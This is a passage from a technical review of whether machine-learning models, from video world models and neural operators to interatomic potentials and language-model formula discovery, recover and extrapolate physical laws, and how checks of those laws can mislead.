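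A probe can succeed even on an untrained network. Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, studied DreamerV3, a network that learns to predict video, on films of a swinging pendulum. Bao searched its internal values for a quantity that, like energy, stays constant during each film but differs between films. In three trained networks, the quantity found had a correlation of about 0.97 with the pendulum's true energy. In six untrained networks, whose weights were still random, the correlation ranged from 0.17 to 0.91. The search was much more flexible than a linear probe because it allowed products of up to four internal values, but the high correlations in some untrained networks show why a probe needs such a network for comparison.

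Bao then ran two tests that a quantity should fail if it can be read from a network's internal state but plays no part in the predictions. In networks trained on a pendulum that gradually loses energy, the same search found nothing that stayed constant. In the second test, the energy-like quantity drifted as the networks forecast on their own, and Bao adjusted their internal state at every step to push it back towards its starting value. This reduced the error over 50 steps by about 3% in all three networks, whereas holding a random quantity constant usually made the error much worse, with a median increase of 54%. The effect is small, and in one of the three networks, 3 of the 20 random quantities did better than the energy-like one. Still, the change in the forecasts is direct evidence that the quantity affects the network's predictions.

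A linear probe shows that a network contains information about the force, and fine-tuning shows whether the network relies on that information when learning a new task from the data supplied. The transformer could have held a rough version of the force among many other quantities without giving it any priority, which would fit both sets of results.

Training a network to report a physical quantity can also change its forecasts. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained transformers that predict binned coordinates, as in the original experiment, and gave some of them a second task. These had to report the planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit:

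$$L = \mu\,(x v_y - y v_x)$$

Here (x, y) is the planet's position relative to the star, $(v_x, v_y)$ is its relative velocity, and μ is a combination of the two masses. The forecasts improved even though the transformer did not use the second output to make them, so the extra task must have altered how it predicts positions. But Christou and colleagues warn that outputting a physical quantity more accurately doesn't automatically make long forecasts more reliable.

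### Newton's law from thirty years of real orbits

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) had already recovered the law of gravitation from real data. They trained on 30 years of NASA's records of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all, at 30-minute intervals. They kept three more years for validation.

The model was a graph network, which represents each body as a point and each pair of bodies as a link. One small neural network calculated the interaction for every link from the displacement between the two bodies. Newton's second and third laws were built into the rest of the model. By the third law, the interaction acted equally and in opposite directions on the two bodies. The model then added up the interactions on each body and, by the second law, divided the total by an adjustable number to get the acceleration.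 That number stood for the body's mass and had to be learned from the orbits.

Lemos and colleagues also rotated the data at random during training, so that the model would not depend on direction, and gave it distances on a logarithmic scale. They then ran symbolic regression on the small network alone. The search tried over a hundred million formulas made from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and the one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity was Newton's:

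$$\mathbf{F} = -\frac{G M_1 M_2}{r^3}\,\mathbf{r}$$

The division by r³ gives an inverse-square force because the vector **r** itself has length r.

This is much stronger evidence of recovery than a successful probe, because the formula can make predictions by itself. But Lemos and colleagues asked a narrower question than Vafa and colleagues did. They built in the assumptions that forces act between pairs of bodies, that one rule covers every pair, and that force divided by mass gives acceleration, so their model only had to find how the force depends on distance and mass. The transformer had to find all of this from lists of coordinates. Lemos and colleagues say the recovery was possible only because of these assumptions, and Vafa and colleagues consider such assumptions a promising way to improve their own models.

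The masses were a harder test, because the researchers had not supplied them. The graph network's estimates were off by about 9% on average. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the small neural network with the formula and fitted the masses again, the average error fell to 1.6%. The largest errors were for bodies that barely affect any others in the data, such as Venus, which has no moon, and Saturn's small moon Phoebe. The path of such a body doesn't depend on its mass, so the orbits contain almost no information about that mass.

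The formula also made better forecasts than the network it came from. The network's accelerations had an error of only about 0.2% on the validation data, but its predicted orbits began to drift from the real ones after several months. With the refitted masses, the formula followed the real orbits over all three validation years as closely as Newton's law with the correct masses. In this case the more law-like model was also the more accurate one, the reverse of what Liu and colleagues found. Their Newtonian network had to estimate each planet's motion from two noisy positions, whereas Lemos and colleagues started their forecasts from accurate ones. Lemos and colleagues had also replaced the network's approximate force with an exact formula.

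## Do models that contain or recover laws transfer better?

Models transfer best when they contain the correct governing equation and solve it for each new case. Using the equation only during training helps much less. In the orbit experiments, the formula that Lemos and colleagues recovered made better forecasts than the network it came from. But a formula that nobody has checked outside its training range can satisfy every known constraint and still extrapolate badly.

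### Four ways to model a reaction

Rowan (2026), in *From Inverse Problems to Neural Operators*, argues that a model generalises beyond its training data only if its mathematical form matches the process that produced the data and the data determine its parameters uniquely.

Rowan's example is a substance that spreads and reacts inside a closed region. Let u be the state at each point and f the rate at which an experimenter adds material there. Once the system has settled,

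$$\kappa \nabla^2 u + \sigma u(1-u^2) + f = 0$$

with u = 0 at the boundary. The first term is diffusion, which evens out differences in u. The second is a reaction that pushes u towards 1 or −1. The experimenter tries several inputs f, measures u, and wants to predict u for other inputs. Rowan compares four methods:

| Method | What the data determine | Expected to generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse problem | The constants κ and σ in the known equation | Yes |
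| SINDy | The coefficients of a list of candidate terms | Yes |
| Neural boundary value problem | A network that replaces the diffusion and reaction terms | No |
| Neural operator | A network that goes directly from f to u | No |

SINDy stands for sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics. Rowan's list has nine candidate terms, such as u, u² and the second derivatives of u. Four of them belong in the true equation, so a successful fit sets the coefficients of the other five to zero. Rowan says the first two methods can discover a mechanism because their parameters, unlike the weights of a network, describe real processes such as diffusion.

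The right form helps a model extrapolate, as a case with uniform f and a distant boundary shows. There u hardly varies from place to place, so the diffusion term is close to zero and σ(u³ − u) = f. With σ = 1, an input of 6 gives u = 2, an input of 24 gives u = 3, and an input of 990 gives u = 10. A network that fitted the range from 6 to 24 perfectly and then continued in a straight line would predict about 40 for an input of 990, instead of 10. With the equation, a 1% error in σ would change the prediction by only about 0.3%.

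In Rowan's computer experiments, the models found by solving the inverse problem and by SINDy remained accurate outside the training region, but those from both neural network methods did not. Rowan also trained ten networks on the same noiseless data from different starting weights. Their predictions agreed inside the training region and disagreed outside it, so the data had not determined a unique model. When a straight line is fitted to data from a quadratic function, the data do determine a unique slope and intercept, but the model has the wrong form.

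Rowan's case against the neural boundary value problem depends on the assumption, taken as an empirical fact, that physical equations have few terms and do not nest one nonlinear function inside another. A deep network does nest them, so it can approximate the true equation but never match its form. Rowan acknowledges that equations may look simple partly because scientists prefer ones that are easy to work with. Rowan has no proof of the main claim, but argues that a model of the wrong form would have to be extraordinarily lucky to extrapolate correctly. The neural operator extrapolated better than the neural boundary value problem, even though the operator does not solve an equation.

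The demand for an exact match seems too strict. Rowan's own definition of generalisation requires only that a model's error stay below a chosen tolerance in a chosen region outside the training data, which an inexact form can achieve. The square-root law is only approximate for a real pendulum, whose period also depends on how widely it swings. For a swing of 20 degrees to each side, the law gives a period about 0.8% too short at every length, but it still extrapolates well from 1 m to 9 m. The argument therefore doesn't justify Rowan's conclusion that foundation models can't generalise beyond their data unless they formulate and solve the governing equation.

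Rowan's data also came from an equation that the two successful methods could represent exactly, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a modeller's equation leaves out something real.

### Solving the equation again for each new case

Wei, Ooi and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Neural Physics Solvers*, measured transfer with a system called NOVA, which combines a network with a known equation. It works in three steps:

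1. Train a convolutional network on simulations for only five passes through the data.
2. Freeze every layer except the last.
3. For each new case, choose the last layer's weights so that the output satisfies the governing equation, the boundary conditions and the starting state as closely as possible.

The third step is fast because the output is a weighted sum of features that the frozen layers have already calculated. For a linear equation, the weights θ are the solution of

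$$\min_\theta \; \lVert A\theta - b\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The matrix A contains the result of applying the equation and the conditions to each feature, b contains the values they require, and λ penalizes large weights. For a nonlinear equation, NOVA repeats the calculation, each time using the previous solution to fill in part of the nonlinear terms. NOVA needs no reference solution for the new case.

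Wei and colleagues tested three kinds of shift. In a diffusion–reaction problem, the training cases started from random noise and the new ones from geometric patterns. In a fluid-flow problem, the training geometries had one to three inlets and the new ones had four. In a heat problem, the formula for the heat source changed. They compared NOVA with a Fourier neural operator and with U-Nets, which are convolutional networks that process an image at several scales. The root-mean-square errors were:

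| Problem | Model | Familiar cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion–reaction | Fourier neural operator | 0.0081 | 0.79 |
| Diffusion–reaction | U-Net | 0.061 | 0.35 |
| Diffusion–reaction | NOVA | 0.0029 | 0.0046 |
| Fluid flow | U-Net | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Fluid flow | NOVA | 0.044 | 0.095 |
| Heat, three new sources | U-Net | 0.15 | 0.45 to 0.97 |
| Heat, three new sources | NOVA | 0.0030 | 0.0026 to 0.030 |

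The Fourier neural operator's error was less than three times NOVA's on familiar diffusion–reaction cases, but 172 times NOVA's on new starting patterns.

Wei and colleagues report that NOVA was on average 99 times more accurate on new cases, but the advantage ranged from 5 to 173 times. It was smallest for fluid flow, where moving to four inlets multiplied NOVA's error by 2.2 and the U-Net's by 2.4. NOVA was more accurate throughout but almost as sensitive to the change. Its largest error at any single point was 1.9, in units where the fluid enters at a speed of 1.

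Nearly all of NOVA's advantage on new diffusion–reaction cases came from the equation. When Wei and colleagues trained NOVA's architecture on data alone for 500 passes, its error on those cases was 0.31. Using the equation to solve for the last layer reduced that error by a factor of nearly 70. The choice of architecture mattered much less. Of the 200 architectures they tried, the one with the lowest training error had an error of 0.0092 after the same step, about twice NOVA's.

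This is strong evidence that having the right equation helps, but it is not evidence that a network had learned one, because the researchers supplied the equation for every new case, including the new heat sources. An ordinary numerical solver also extrapolates because it is given the equation, and one produced the reference answers for the new diffusion–reaction cases.

NOVA's accuracy on unfamiliar shapes was useful in design. Wei and colleagues used NOVA to guide a program that generates layouts for fluidic chips, which carry liquids through small channels. With NOVA trained on only 45 geometries, the program produced designs whose pressure drop was about 15% lower on average, and a full flow simulation confirmed the reduction. Using the U-Net as the guide produced no significant improvement.

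### Thrown objects and collisions

In *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) trained transformers to predict the motion of a thrown object, and of two objects that collide elastically, from the first few frames. They gave the transformers no equation, and tested them on objects with initial speeds and sizes outside the training data.

Zhang and colleagues compared a standard transformer with a version in which they replaced half of certain units with ones that either pass their input on unchanged or square it. Both versions had almost no training error, but the modified one had a lower error on the unfamiliar motions, averaged over five runs.

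The new units suit these tasks. The pull of gravity on a thrown object is constant, so the Verlet formula makes its next height a linear function of the last two, however fast it was thrown. Units that pass on their input unchanged can represent this relation exactly. In a head-on elastic collision, the first object's new velocity is

$$v_1' = \frac{(m_1-m_2)\,v_1 + 2m_2 v_2}{m_1+m_2}$$

This is linear in the velocities too, though not in the masses.

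Zhang and colleagues conclude that the modified transformer captured the underlying laws better. Both versions fitted the training data almost perfectly, so a better fit can't explain the difference. But the researchers compared only prediction errors and did not recover a law from either version. The new units may extrapolate in a way that happens to suit these motions, as tanh networks do for the tanh function. Zhang and colleagues describe their experiments as small proof-of-concept demonstrations.

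Most of their paper is theory about binary data that arise from hidden variables. They prove that a model that learns a very large number of tasks, and solves them in the simplest way possible, recovers the hidden variables up to their order and sign. This requires simple tasks to be at least slightly more common than they would be if every possible task were equally likely. Without that preference, representations that scramble the hidden variables are just as simple on average as the true ones. Like Rowan's argument, the result therefore depends on the assumption that the world is simple.

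A further theorem compares two solutions to a new task, both with zero error on the training distribution. The one that uses the hidden variables also has zero error on a wider distribution. The simplest direct solution has a mean squared error above 1 on the wider distribution, which is worse than always answering 0, since the correct answers are all 1 or −1. The theorem covers only tasks that become much simpler once the hidden variables are known.

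### Same equation, different loads

The strongest contrary evidence comes from a much simpler equation. Queiruga, Gutman-Solo and Jiang (2026), in *Interpretability and Generalization Bounds for Learning Spatial Physics*, studied the Poisson equation in one dimension:

$$-k\,\frac{d^2u}{dx^2} = f(x), \qquad u(0) = u(1) = 0$$

One can think of u as the sag of a stretched string with fixed ends, f as the load on it and k as its tension. On a grid of points, the exact solution is a matrix A times the list of loads. The natural model is therefore u = Wf, where W is a matrix of adjustable weights. This model has the same form as the exact solution, so one might expect it to learn the law easily.

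Queiruga and colleagues prove that it often doesn't. If training starts from the weights W₀, it converges to

$$W^* = AP + W_0(I - P)$$

where I is the identity matrix and P is the projection onto the space of loads that one can make by adding and scaling the training loads. Within that space the model's response is correct. For the remaining part of a load, the weights keep their starting values, however much data the model receives. On a grid of 22 points, for example, cubic polynomials cover only 4 of the 22 independent directions that a load can have.

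If all the training loads are uniform and the weights start at zero, the model learns the right sag for every uniform load, so its held-out error is zero. Consider a new load that pushes the left half of the string down and the right half up with equal force. This load averages to zero, so it has no uniform part, and the model predicts no sag. The real string bends into an S, and its maximum sag is a quarter of what a uniform load of the same strength would cause.

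To see how far the problem extends, Queiruga and colleagues devised a form of cross-validation in which the folds are families of functions. They built 25 datasets of 10,000 examples each. One used piecewise linear loads, which are straight between grid points. The other 24 used polynomials, sines or cosines, with eight levels of complexity for each. For each type of model, they trained one model per dataset and tested it on all 25, which gives a 25 × 25 grid of errors.

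The matrix model was accurate on any family of loads contained in its training family. On other families, its error could be around ten billion times larger. A small neural network was accurate mainly on the family it was trained on. DeepONets and Fourier neural operators, designed for differential equations, had similar gaps in transfer. Noise in the data raised the lowest achievable error but did not change the pattern. The matrix model behaved similarly on two other linear equations.

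A physics-informed DeepONet, which is trained to reduce violations of the governing equation rather than match known solutions, had the same gaps and a higher error even on its own training family. The gaps probably remain because training reduces violations only for the loads it includes, so the model's response to other loads is unconstrained. NOVA avoids this by solving the equation for each new case.

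Fitting the constant k in the known equation was a different matter. Queiruga and colleagues approximated the second derivative from three neighbouring points:

$$\frac{d^2u}{dx^2} \approx \frac{u_{i-1} - 2u_i + u_{i+1}}{\Delta x^2}$$

For constant or linear loads, this gives k exactly. For more complicated loads, the approximation is slightly off, and fitting changes k to compensate. More varied training data can therefore make this model worse, although it improves the matrix model. The effect is small for smooth loads. With quadratic loads and a spacing of 1/22, the formula Queiruga and colleagues derive gives a k only about 0.1% too low. Halving the spacing would reduce that error to about a quarter of its size.

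Queiruga and colleagues warn that even the strongest physical assumptions may not remove the influence of the training data. Their results support this for physics-informed training, but much less for a known equation with one unknown constant. The results also fit Rowan's two conditions, because the matrix model always had the right form but failed when the data did not determine its weights.

The matrix model did recover the true solution when Queiruga and colleagues trained it on piecewise linear loads. These loads can take any value at each grid point, so they cover all 22 directions, and P becomes the identity matrix. On that grid, polynomials and sines are combinations of loads like those in the training data. The model transferred to them because its training data covered every direction, not because it had worked out a law from a few cases.

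### Reading the response from the model

Queiruga and colleagues also propose a test of law that needs no new solutions. A Green's function gives the response at a point x to a concentrated load at a point s. For the string with k = 1, it is

$$G(s,x) = \begin{cases} x(1-s) & x < s \\ s(1-x) & x \ge s \end{cases}$$

This is a triangle with its peak at the load. Any load is a sum of concentrated ones, so these triangles determine the string's response to every load.

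The Green's function can be extracted from a model by giving it a load of 1 at a single grid point and 0 everywhere else, recording the output, and repeating this for every point. In the matrix model, the outputs are the columns of W. A deeper network that had learned the equation would have to get these outputs right.

The matrix model trained on cubic loads had a very low error, and its W looked roughly like the true matrix. The inverse of W should have contained the three-point formula for the second derivative, with non-zero entries only on the diagonal and beside it, but it looked nothing like that. A rapidly alternating load hardly bends the string, so errors in the response to such loads barely change W but greatly change its inverse. Only training on piecewise linear loads gave a reliable inverse.

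The test also worked on some deeper models. A small neural network and a DeepONet produced recognisable triangles after training on piecewise linear loads, but no clear structure after training on cubic ones, even though their training error was low. The Fourier neural operator produced only somewhat visible triangles, and only after one of the training runs. The test depends on responses adding up, so it applies to linear equations, and whoever uses it has to know what the Green's function should look like.

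### Formulas proposed by language models

When nobody knows the true equation, researchers can only check a proposed law against data and known constraints. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, built a benchmark of 118 problems from six disciplines that scores each check separately. They tested 14 language models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model could analyse the data with Python before submitting a formula.

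The score for numerical fit compares the formula's error m on held-out data with the error $m_{\text{ref}}$ of the best published formula:

$$S_N = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{m}{2\,m_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

A score of 0.5 means the error matches that of the published formula, 1 is perfect, and 0 means at least twice the published error. Problems scored by R² use an equivalent rule. The held-out data sometimes lie beyond the training range or come from new materials, so the test can be harder than one that uses a random split.

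The score for scientific validity, $S_V$, is the share of a problem's checks that the formula passes. Huang and colleagues took these checks from the scientific literature. One example is that a formula must behave sensibly at extreme values. A formula gets zero if it contains a hidden lookup table or too many fitted constants. A language model runs the checks, and its results agreed well with those of human experts.

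Fit and validity scores were only weakly related. When Huang and colleagues compared pairs of models on the same problem, the formula with the better fit had the higher validity score in 53.6% of cases, where chance would give 50%. They counted each tie in validity as half a case, which pulls the figure towards 50%. When the gap in fit was large, agreement rose to 66.4%.

In one problem, models had to describe how readily gold captures neutrons of different energies. Capture rises to a sharp peak, called a resonance, at certain energies. Qwen3.7-Max submitted the best-fitting formula, with an $S_N$ of 0.73, so its error was 46% below that of the published formula. But the formula included a second resonance near 47 electronvolts that was not in the data. The tail of this extra peak may have corrected small errors at other energies. The formula passed only two of the five validity checks and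 also failed the check for hidden tables and excess constants, so its $S_V$ was zero.

Success on real data was also a poor guide to whether a model could recover a law. For each problem, Huang and colleagues built a simulator that ran on a hidden equation, a new variant of a published formula, and let the models choose their own experiments. GPT-5.5 recovered the whole hidden equation for how a crystal's refractive index depends on wavelength, but its formula for real crystals scored 0.21 for fit, with an error 58% above the reference. For rising atmospheric carbon dioxide, GPT-5.5 recovered only the general trend of the hidden equation, but its formula for the real data scored 0.78 and beat the reference. The real and simulated problems had different equations, so these cases do not show that a correct law fits badly.

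Proton data allow a more direct comparison. Physicists scatter electrons off protons to learn how the proton's electric charge is spread out, and they compare the result with a standard formula. The models had to predict the ratio of the measured result to the formula's value as a function of Q², which measures how hard the electron hits the proton. The 37 training points had Q² up to 1.83, and the test points ranged from 2.07 to 5.85.

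GPT-5.4-mini's formula passed every validity check but scored 0.44, with an error 12% above the reference. Eight of the 14 models scored zero for fit, and seven of those eight had perfect validity scores. Before submitting, GPT-5.4-mini fitted several physically plausible formulas, all with a training error of about 0.012. At Q² = 5.85, their predictions for the ratio ranged from 0.088 to 1.02.

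## Can a model pass a test of physical law and still be wrong?

A model can pass a test of physical law and still be wrong. GPT-5.4-mini's formulas for the proton data, for example, were all physically plausible but disagreed too much to all be right. This can happen because a constraint rules out only some wrong answers, a law holds only within its domain, or several laws fit the same data. In some fields, nobody has a usable law to test against.

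### A spring with the wrong stiffness

A mass m on a spring of stiffness k feels a force −kx when it is a distance x from its resting position. It oscillates with the frequency

$$f = \frac{1}{2\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{m}}$$

Suppose that a model has learned a stiffness k′ that is 20% too low. Its total energy is E′ = ½mv² + ½k′x², where v is the velocity. The acceleration in the model is −k′x/m, so its energy changes at the rate

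$$\frac{dE'}{dt} = mv\left(-\frac{k'x}{m}\right) + k'xv = 0$$

The model conserves energy exactly, whatever the value of k′. But its frequency is √0.8 ≈ 0.894 times the true one, or about 11% too low. After about five oscillations, the model puts the mass on the opposite side of equilibrium from where it really is.

The model passes because the test compares its forces only with its own energy. Calculating the true energy, ½mv² + ½kx², along the model's path would expose the error, because that energy drops by 20% between the end of each swing and the middle. But this calculation requires knowing the true stiffness, k, as well as the form of the law.

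### Fourteen checks of an interatomic potential

In *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, Jonas Hänseroth and Christian Dreßler present PESCERT, a program that runs fourteen checks on a potential without any DFT calculations. The checks cover symmetry, the agreement between energy, forces and stress, behaviour at a constant temperature, and smoothness. Each check measures a violation d and turns it into a score

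$$S = e^{-d/\lambda}$$

where λ is a tolerance fixed for that check. A score of 1 is perfect. The overall score is the geometric mean of the separate scores, so a single very low one pulls it down sharply. Among 64 pretrained potentials, the overall scores ranged from 0.01 to 0.95.

Hänseroth and Dreßler call a high score necessary but not sufficient. The Lennard-Jones formula scores 0.99, although it describes most real materials badly. A model can also pass a check of one physical law while breaking another. One check is to run a simulation forward for 100 steps, reverse all the velocities and run it back, which should return the atoms to where they started. Hänseroth and Dreßler tried this on a Lennard-Jones cluster after rotating every force by about 3 degrees. The atoms returned almost perfectly, because the Verlet method is reversible for any force that depends only on the atoms' current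 positions. Yet the cluster's energy, which should have stayed constant, rose by 3.3 eV in a run of 800 femtoseconds.

Hänseroth and Dreßler also developed the six potentials in *ILMlip*, which score between 0.89 and 0.93 on PESCERT. One of these potentials predicted the melting points of seven metals and salts with an average error of 58 K. But it underestimated the densities of molten alkali chlorides by 11 to 18%, which means that the ions were 4 to 7% too far apart on average.

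Part of this error comes from the training data, which were calculated with PBE, a common version of DFT, without a correction for dispersion. Dispersion is a weak attraction that arises when the electron clouds of neighbouring atoms fluctuate together. If someone added this attraction to the potential's energy as a smooth function of the distances between atoms, the forces and stresses would still follow from the energy. The symmetry and conservation checks would therefore give the same results, although the density would change.

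A higher PESCERT score doesn't imply a more accurate potential either. Of the six potentials, the smallest has the highest overall score (0.931) but a held-out force error of 123 meV/Å, while the largest has the lowest score (0.887) and an error of 67 meV/Å.

The best defence of such checks is that they can find faults that accuracy measures miss. Hänseroth and Dreßler fine-tuned the potential MACE-MP-0 on 572 DFT calculations of a sulfur atom hopping between sites in molybdenum disulfide. They used three methods. The first adjusted all the weights freely. The second, LoRA, trained small additional matrices and left the original weights unchanged. The third, multi-head training, continued to use some of the original training data. All three versions reproduced the energy barrier for the hop. The researchers then simulated a different sulfur crystal:

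| Method | Held-out force error (eV/Å) | PESCERT score | Simulation of the other crystal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights free | 0.055 | 0.04 | Failed at step 140 |
| LoRA | 0.060 | 0.88 | Completed 10,000 steps |
| Multi-head | 0.151 | 0.99 | Completed 10,000 steps |

The MACE version with the lowest force error heated the crystal to nearly 2,000 K within 100 steps. It still had perfect symmetry and conservative forces, because MACE's design guarantees both. It failed other checks, including a check that the interaction among three atoms fades as one of them moves away.

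The overall score of 0.04 depends partly on an arbitrary minimum. The three-atom score was practically zero, and PESCERT raises any score below 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹². With a minimum of 10⁻⁶, the overall score would have been about 0.11. The separate scores are therefore more informative than their average.

### A failed check that may be a false alarm

One check gave a surprising result for ILMlip. The stress in a crystal is the force per unit of area that neighbouring parts of it exert on each other. It must equal the change in energy per unit of volume and strain, where strain is the relative change in size or shape:

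$$\sigma_{ij} = \frac{1}{V}\frac{\partial E}{\partial \varepsilon_{ij}}$$

PESCERT deforms the crystal slightly in each direction, calculates the stress from the change in energy, and compares it with the stress the potential outputs. The violation d is the difference between the two stresses divided by the stress calculated from the energy, and λ is 0.05.

Hänseroth and Dreßler trained ten versions of a potential from the same starting point and averaged their weights. According to *ILMlip*, the averaged potential fails the stress check with a score of 0.78, and the single, unaveraged potential passes with 0.86. That difference is smaller than "pass" and "fail" suggest. The two potentials had almost identical held-out energy errors, at 19.1 and 19.3 meV per atom.

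ILMlip calculates stress by differentiating the energy, so the two agree whatever the weights are, and averaging the weights can't have broken the law. The likelier cause is numerical. Most of the test crystals have the dimensions found in experiments, where the stress is close to zero, and dividing by a very small stress magnifies errors. An error of 0.0001 eV/Å³ is 1% of a stress of 0.01 and gives a score of 0.82, but it is 20% of a stress of 0.0005 and gives a score of 0.02.

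Averaging may have slightly changed the size at which one element's crystal has no stress, bringing the test crystal close to that size. The published scores are averages over ten elements and are consistent with this explanation. If nine elements averaged 0.86 and the tenth scored 0.06, the result would be 0.78. Repeating the check on crystals stretched by a few per cent, where the stress is larger, would show whether the explanation is right.

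### A pendulum with wide swings

A test can also mislead when the law behind it doesn't apply. The formula T = 2π√(L/g) is accurate only for small swings. If a pendulum swings to an angle θ on each side, its true period is

$$T = \frac{2\pi\sqrt{L/g}}{M\big(1, \cos(\theta/2)\big)} \approx 2\pi\sqrt{\frac{L}{g}}\left(1 + \frac{\theta^2}{16}\right)$$

The approximation on the right holds for small angles in radians. M is the arithmetic–geometric mean, found by repeatedly replacing two numbers with their average and the square root of their product until they match. For a swing of 90 degrees, the numbers 1 and 0.707 become 0.854 and 0.841, and then both become 0.847.

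For swings spread evenly from 0 to 20 degrees, the small-angle formula for a pendulum's period is off by about 0.25% on average, which ordinary timing errors would hide. At 90 degrees, the formula gives a period about 15% too short. For a 1 m pendulum, it gives 2.01 seconds instead of 2.37.

The small-angle formula gives the wrong period at 90 degrees but still passes the scaling test, because making a pendulum four times longer doubles its period at any fixed angle. A test requiring the same period at every angle would be worse, because the small-angle formula would pass and an accurate model would fail. Li, Yang and colleagues avoided this kind of mistake by choosing not to apply the law for incompressible flow to air moving near the speed of sound.

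The remedy is to state the law together with the domain where it holds. The term θ²/16 gives the approximate size of the error, so the formula is accurate to about 1% for swings up to 0.4 radians, or about 23 degrees. For wider swings, a better test checks the model against the full equation of motion, which contains sin θ instead of θ.

This remedy requires a more general theory. Without one, researchers can find the limits of a law only by taking measurements beyond the range where they already trust it. Galileo believed that a pendulum's period was the same for wide and narrow swings, and Christiaan Huygens later showed that it was not.

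### Two equations with the same solution

Even perfect data may fit more than one law. *Symbolic recovery of PDEs from measurement data* gives an example, which works as follows when its constant is 1. Suppose that researchers measure the concentration u of a substance along a channel, at position x and time t, and find

$$u(x,t) = e^{x-t}$$

This function satisfies both of these equations:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = -u \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = -\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}$$

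The first equation describes a substance that decays where it is, and the second describes one that drifts along the channel at a speed of 1 without decaying. The data can't distinguish them because u and ∂u/∂x are the same function here. Any equation of the form ∂u/∂t = a₁u + a₂∂u/∂x also fits perfectly if a₁ + a₂ = −1. Held-out measurements from the same experiment would not help, since all these equations predict them without error.

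Scholl, Bacho and colleagues (2024) studied when a function uniquely determines its differential equation. They give necessary and sufficient conditions for several classes of equation, and algorithms that check for uniqueness without a formula for the function. If the equation is a sum of candidate terms with unknown coefficients, the coefficients are unique only if no term is a linear combination of the others on the measured data. Measurement noise makes identical terms look slightly different, so a program needs a threshold for deciding when two terms are too similar to tell apart. *Robust identifiability for symbolic recovery of differential equations* (2024) derives such thresholds.

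To decide between decay and drift, the researchers need a different starting state. Suppose they release the substance as a bump, $e^{-x^2}$. After 2 units of time, the concentration at x = 2 would be $e^{-6}$ ≈ 0.002 if the substance decays and 1 if it drifts, so even a crude measurement would show which is happening. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) makes the general point that if two laws predict the same observations, more of those observations can't distinguish them, and researchers need an experiment for which the predictions differ.

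If the researchers already know that the substance can't disappear, they can also rule out decay without another experiment. In the spring example, the motion alone determines only the ratio k/m, because doubling both the mass and the stiffness leaves the frequency the same. Hanging a known weight from the spring and measuring how far it stretches would give k separately.

Researchers can't always choose the starting state. *How much can one learn a partial differential equation from its solution?* (2022) therefore considers what they can learn from a single run of a system. When several runs are available, combining them can help. *Physics-informed learning of governing equations from scarce data* (2020) reports a test on Burgers' equation with three different sets of starting and boundary conditions and 10% noise. The result was

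$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = -1.006\,u\frac{\partial u}{\partial x} + 0.0039\,\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x^2}$$

The recovered equation has the correct form, and its first coefficient is almost exactly the true value of −1. But the second coefficient, the viscosity, should be about 0.0032, so the recovered value is over 20% too high. As with the spring, the wrong constant makes the predictions wrong even though the form is right. The width of a shock (a very steep front) is proportional to the viscosity in this equation, so predicted shocks would be over 20% too wide.

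### Toxicity and many electrons

Nobody knows an equation that gives a molecule's toxicity from its structure. Toxicity depends on which proteins the molecule binds to, how the body breaks it down, and how much of it reaches each organ.

Some metamorphic tests, which compare two of a model's own outputs, still work. For example, a prediction should not change when a chemist writes the same molecule in a different notation. But even familiar symmetries can fail for toxicity. A molecule and its mirror image have the same energy in isolation, yet one may be much more toxic because the body's proteins are not symmetric, so a test that required equal toxicity would penalise a correct model. Beyond these limited checks, researchers have to rely on measured toxicities, preferably for molecules unlike those in the training data.

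The law governing electrons, the Schrödinger equation, is known but usually takes too much computation to solve exactly. It describes all the electrons in a molecule together, so storing its solution on a coarse grid, with 10 points in each direction for every electron, requires 10³ᴺ numbers for N electrons. A water molecule has ten electrons and would need 10³⁰. Because electrons are identical, this can be reduced by a factor of about 3.6 million, but that still leaves far too many numbers to store.

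Chemists therefore use DFT, and the total error of a potential trained on it splits into two parts:

$$E_{\text{model}} - E_{\text{true}} = (E_{\text{model}} - E_{\text{DFT}}) + (E_{\text{DFT}} - E_{\text{true}})$$

Held-out error usually measures only the first part, and checks of a potential's internal consistency don't reveal the second.

In *Transferability and Accuracy of Ionic Liquid Simulations* (2024), a machine-learned potential put the density of a salt that is liquid near room temperature at 1.61 g/cm³, about 5% below the measured value of just under 1.7. The paper suggests that the PBE functional may be responsible. A traditional potential matched the measured density almost exactly, but this was not an independent test because its developers had adjusted its charges to produce that match.

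Researchers can estimate the second part of the error by comparing DFT with experiments, or with more exact calculations on small molecules. They can also test DFT against constraints that the unknown exact method must satisfy. According to Hänseroth and Dreßler, PBE satisfies a handful of these, and a later version called SCAN satisfies all seventeen that are known to apply to methods of its type. But satisfying constraints doesn't guarantee accuracy here either, as PBE's densities for molten salts show.

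### Optimising for a published check

If developers design potentials to score well on PESCERT, its scores could become as uninformative as those from a heavily used validation set. Hänseroth and Dreßler argue that this is much less of a risk, because the program generates test structures on demand and compares the results with exact targets. There is no fixed test set to overfit, and a potential that satisfies the checks more closely is physically more consistent.

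Anyone can repeat a constraint check on thousands of new structures because it needs no reference data, whereas replacing an overused validation set requires new data. Each repeated check still measures how far the potential violates the constraint on those structures, no matter how often developers have optimised for that constraint.

The new structures have to differ enough from those used in training. PESCERT's standard tests use small structures made of a single element, such as clusters of 13 atoms. Changing the random seed changes details such as the directions of rotation, but it does not add compounds, surfaces or liquids. A developer could train a potential to behave well on small clusters without improving it elsewhere. Similarly, the network that Queiruga and colleagues trained to satisfy the Poisson equation satisfied it only for the kinds of load in its training data.

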